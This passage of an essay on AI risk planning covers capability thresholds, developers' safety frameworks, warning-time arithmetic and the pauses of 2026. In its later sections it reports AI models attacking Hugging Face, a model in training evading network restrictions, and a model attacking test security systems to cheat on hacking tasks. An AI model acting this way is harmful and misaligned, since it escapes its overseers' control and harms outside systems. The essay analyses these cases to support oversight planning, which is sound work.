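| Capability, 10-point scale | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 10-point scale | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 10-point scale | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 10-point scale | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
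| Impact, 10-point scale | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the researchers adjusted it because they ran many tests. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June. In June, participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

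These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about bias or job losses. Participants answered after reading a single set of headlines, so the experiments could not measure the effect of years of such coverage. In a University of Zurich news release, Emma Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The published results also compare one set of AI risks with another, so they don't show whether worry about AI reduces concern about pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

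Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If so, messages about existential risk may be too weak to distract the public much, which fits what Hoes and Gilardi found.

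People can worry more about AI without worrying less about pandemics, but research funding from a fixed budget involves a trade-off. If a funder raises AI's share of that budget from 30 to 50 per cent, all other causes together lose 29 per cent of their money. 80,000 Hours made a choice of this kind in 2025, when it moved its proactive effort to AGI. It openly explained why, so "distraction" is the wrong word, but other causes still lost some of its help.

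The loss may be smaller for research as a whole, because some donors to AI safety would not otherwise have paid for vaccines, and interest in one existential risk can bring money to the others. Testing this would require comparing, over several years, what particular funders gave to biosecurity, nuclear policy and climate work before and after they began to expect advanced AI sooner.

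## Planning by measured capability instead of by year

A funder who cuts biosecurity grants because advanced AI might arrive by 2030 is relying on a date that could be wrong by decades. Planners can avoid some of that risk by basing decisions on what AI systems can do. They name a dangerous ability, test new systems for it, and commit in advance to a response if a system has it. People who expect the ability in two years and people who expect it in forty can agree on such a plan, because it requires little more than testing until systems come close to having the ability.

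### From canaries to commitments

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed an early version of planning by measured capability in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They wanted early warnings of large changes in AI, like those coal miners got from canaries, which poisonous gas affected before it affected people. In their method, experts list the milestones that might lead to some outcome, such as high-level machine intelligence, and draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would open several routes to the outcome. The warning would give the public and legislators time to debate a response, though nobody has committed to responding.

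Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with the model delayed if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky calls such a capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model could do this would have to make sure that determined users could not get such advice from it and that terrorists could not steal it. A developer unable to do both should not even store the model.

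Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is the hard part. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but volunteers could attempt similar steps with a harmless microbe. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel and record where the advice helped most. The cheapest and most common tests ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but passing them doesn't show that it is.

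Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, matched levels of ability to increasingly strict safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar framework that December. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated "High" in a category such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

### How early the warning must come

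Safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to start before a model reaches the dangerous level. If an ability doubles every D months and the safeguard takes L months, work must begin when the ability is at this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−L/D)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place and capability doubles every 4 months, capability will double three times before the safeguard is ready, so the warning must come at one eighth of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 7 months, the warning can come as late as about three tenths of that level.

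Both doubling times are for METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while recent estimates of the doubling time, including the AI Futures Project's, are close to four months. The table is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work.

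| Time needed to build the safeguard | Warning level if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Warning level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 119 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 2 years | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 5 years | 18 seconds | 25 minutes |

A planner who expects a 7-month doubling time will start building the 12-month safeguard at 49 hours. If the true doubling time is four months, the dangerous model will arrive less than seven months later, when the safeguard is little more than half built. Planners who use thresholds don't need a date for AGI, but they still have to forecast how fast the ability will grow and how long the safeguard will take to build.

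Infrequent testing shortens the warning a developer gets. In an October 2024 policy update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). An ability that doubles every four months can grow 2.8-fold in six months. To be sure of 12 months' notice, a developer that tests every six months has to allow for 18 months of growth, which lowers the warning level from one eighth to about one twenty-third. Anthropic's first policy had called for a sixfold buffer, but the company acknowledged in the same update that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence.

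The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If AI speeds up AI research and cuts the doubling time from four months to two halfway through the year, the ability again doubles four and a half times before the safeguard is ready.

Setting every warning level very low would produce false alarms, which waste substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

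### OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's response to its models' growing hacking ability is the best example so far of a threshold working as intended. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard hacking contest, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

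OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after the first High model. If OpenAI had started work in February on a safeguard that took a year to build, the safeguard would have been five months late.

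Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said this threshold sounded "extremely high". Astra met it less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version. In expert-led tests, Astra found new flaws in a browser, combined them into an attack, and ran commands on the host computer.

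OpenAI had said in advance what a Critical rating would require, and it acted while the rating was still uncertain. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, then released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. It could move this quickly because it was adding to safeguards it had strengthened with each launch since February, and because it delayed part of the work. It also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

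The tests and the rating scale then began to reach their upper limits. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so that test could not distinguish it from a stronger successor. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, and built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Critical is the framework's top rating, so an even more dangerous model could not receive a higher one. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Many of its thresholds dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

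METR had the same difficulty with its time horizons. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In the table's example, both warning levels for a 12-month safeguard are above 16 hours, so someone relying on METR's tasks could not have told whether a model had reached either one.

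### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it has found much harder to measure. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

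The productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated was much larger than the measured speedup in AI capability. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

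The 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so we can't tell from it whether progress has doubled. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been passed.

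Anthropic was then preparing to go public, so it had to describe such risks to investors. In an early November version of its prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day the company said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

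The two statements are compatible, because a rate of progress can be seen only after several models exist. A company that waited for proof would have lost months of warning. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic conceded in its filing that it had not always recognised acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. Relying on expected progress was therefore sensible, but it also means that Anthropic declared a capability threshold met based on a forecast.

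Even informed people can be far off in such forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's public report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by arguing that explaining what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but the cuts leave governments and rivals unable to verify a measurement on which their own responses might depend.

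### The promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

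Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The strictest requirements included security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible".

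These are real problems with the original promise, and Karnofsky argued for the change. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz replied that people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

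Mowshowitz's criticism is the more important one for a planner outside the company. A promise to stop is most valuable when the developer would lose the most by stopping, which is also when it has the most reason to revise the promise. Anthropic may have been right that a lone pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, but a ministry or foundation that had counted on the pledge would still have needed a new plan.

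Anthropic replaced some of its firm promises with public goals that have target dates. In February it set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could get round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its outside testers combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Part of a system designed to avoid planning by date therefore uses dates again, which is reasonable because engineers need deadlines.

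### What caused the pauses of 2026

If capability thresholds had governed AI development in 2026, most pauses should have followed test results. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times, for various reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped runs in its research clusters in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
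| July to August | OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release | The break-in, together with early results from Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused work on Astra that lacked stricter controls | A possible Critical rating |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of the same kind | The break-in, together with early results from Astra |
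| From 20 September | OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got round network restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorised behaviour |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and a pause in general releases of new advanced models | No specific incident, according to its chief executive |

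Only the 7 August pause clearly resulted from a capability threshold alone. The length of the September halt comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now trains its leading models without live internet access and reviews their safety before each new stage of use.

The break-in also exposed a weakness in setting thresholds by capability. The models that attacked Hugging Face did not include Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so systems below the top threshold caused serious unintended harm. OpenAI later tested models on hard or impossible hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests, and the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only one kind of temptation, but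 they illustrate how a stronger model can be less dangerous in some situations. A planner therefore also needs triggers for bad behaviour, such as evading a restriction.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Dario Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. He said the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay came twenty days after Anthropic declared its research threshold met. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. This wait addresses the danger behind the threshold, so the declaration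 may well have contributed to the delay.

Pausing can make up for a late warning, but only for as long as a company is willing to wait. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier example, with a 12-month safeguard and a 4-month doubling time, a six-week pause means the warning can come at about one sixth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth.

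Amodei also asked for a law that would stop developers from training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A law would bind a developer more firmly than its own policy, and would reduce its fear that rivals will continue if it pauses. But regulators would still need tests they could defend in court, and Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests that such tests are hard to produce in time.

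### Decisions that still need a timeline

Thresholds are most useful for decisions that people can carry out within weeks or months. Without relying on predictions about 2029 or 2045, a developer can use them to decide whether to release a model, who may use its most dangerous abilities, how closely to guard it and when to interrupt training. A hospital could likewise agree to replace vulnerable software faster once models can attack it without expert help.

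Planners cannot use capability thresholds to decide when to start work that takes decades. An international inspectorate that takes ten years to set up, for example, might need to be ready for models that can do 160-hour tasks. If the length of tasks AI can manage doubles every 4 months, the founders would have to begin when AI could manage tasks of only about half a millisecond. Nobody could recognise a warning in such a system. The founders would have to act on a forecast instead, as must a student choosing a doctorate or a charity recruiting teenagers.

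Many dangers also have no test. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would track a risk only if it could be measured. This rule is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it leaves out harms that develop across society. Testing a single model would not reveal that officials were losing the skill to make decisions without machines, or that a few people were gradually gaining control of a government. Planners have to watch institutions for these changes and estimate how long they have to prevent them.

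People can stop taking even a measurable threshold seriously as they get used to the ability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and the essay argues that companies should now act as if they had made that commitment. This proposal helps guard against complacency, but people in 2020 may also have misjudged which behaviour would be dangerous. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore record why it matters, so that later readers can tell whether new evidence has undercut that reason or competition has only made the threshold inconvenient.

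A funder also needs a timeline to decide how quickly to spend an endowment, how to divide effort between preparing for early and late AI arrival, and how much pandemic risk remains to prevent before AI changes the problem. Funders can improve these plans by setting thresholds for when to revise them. The forum reader who asked 80,000 Hours to commit to broadening its focus again if AI fell short by 2030 was asking for such a threshold with a deadline.

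Planners can use both forecasts and measured capabilities for projects that take a long time to prepare. In July, researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI before anyone needed them. A government could use a forecast to decide when to train inspectors and negotiate their access to data centres, and a capability threshold to decide when to order a slowdown.
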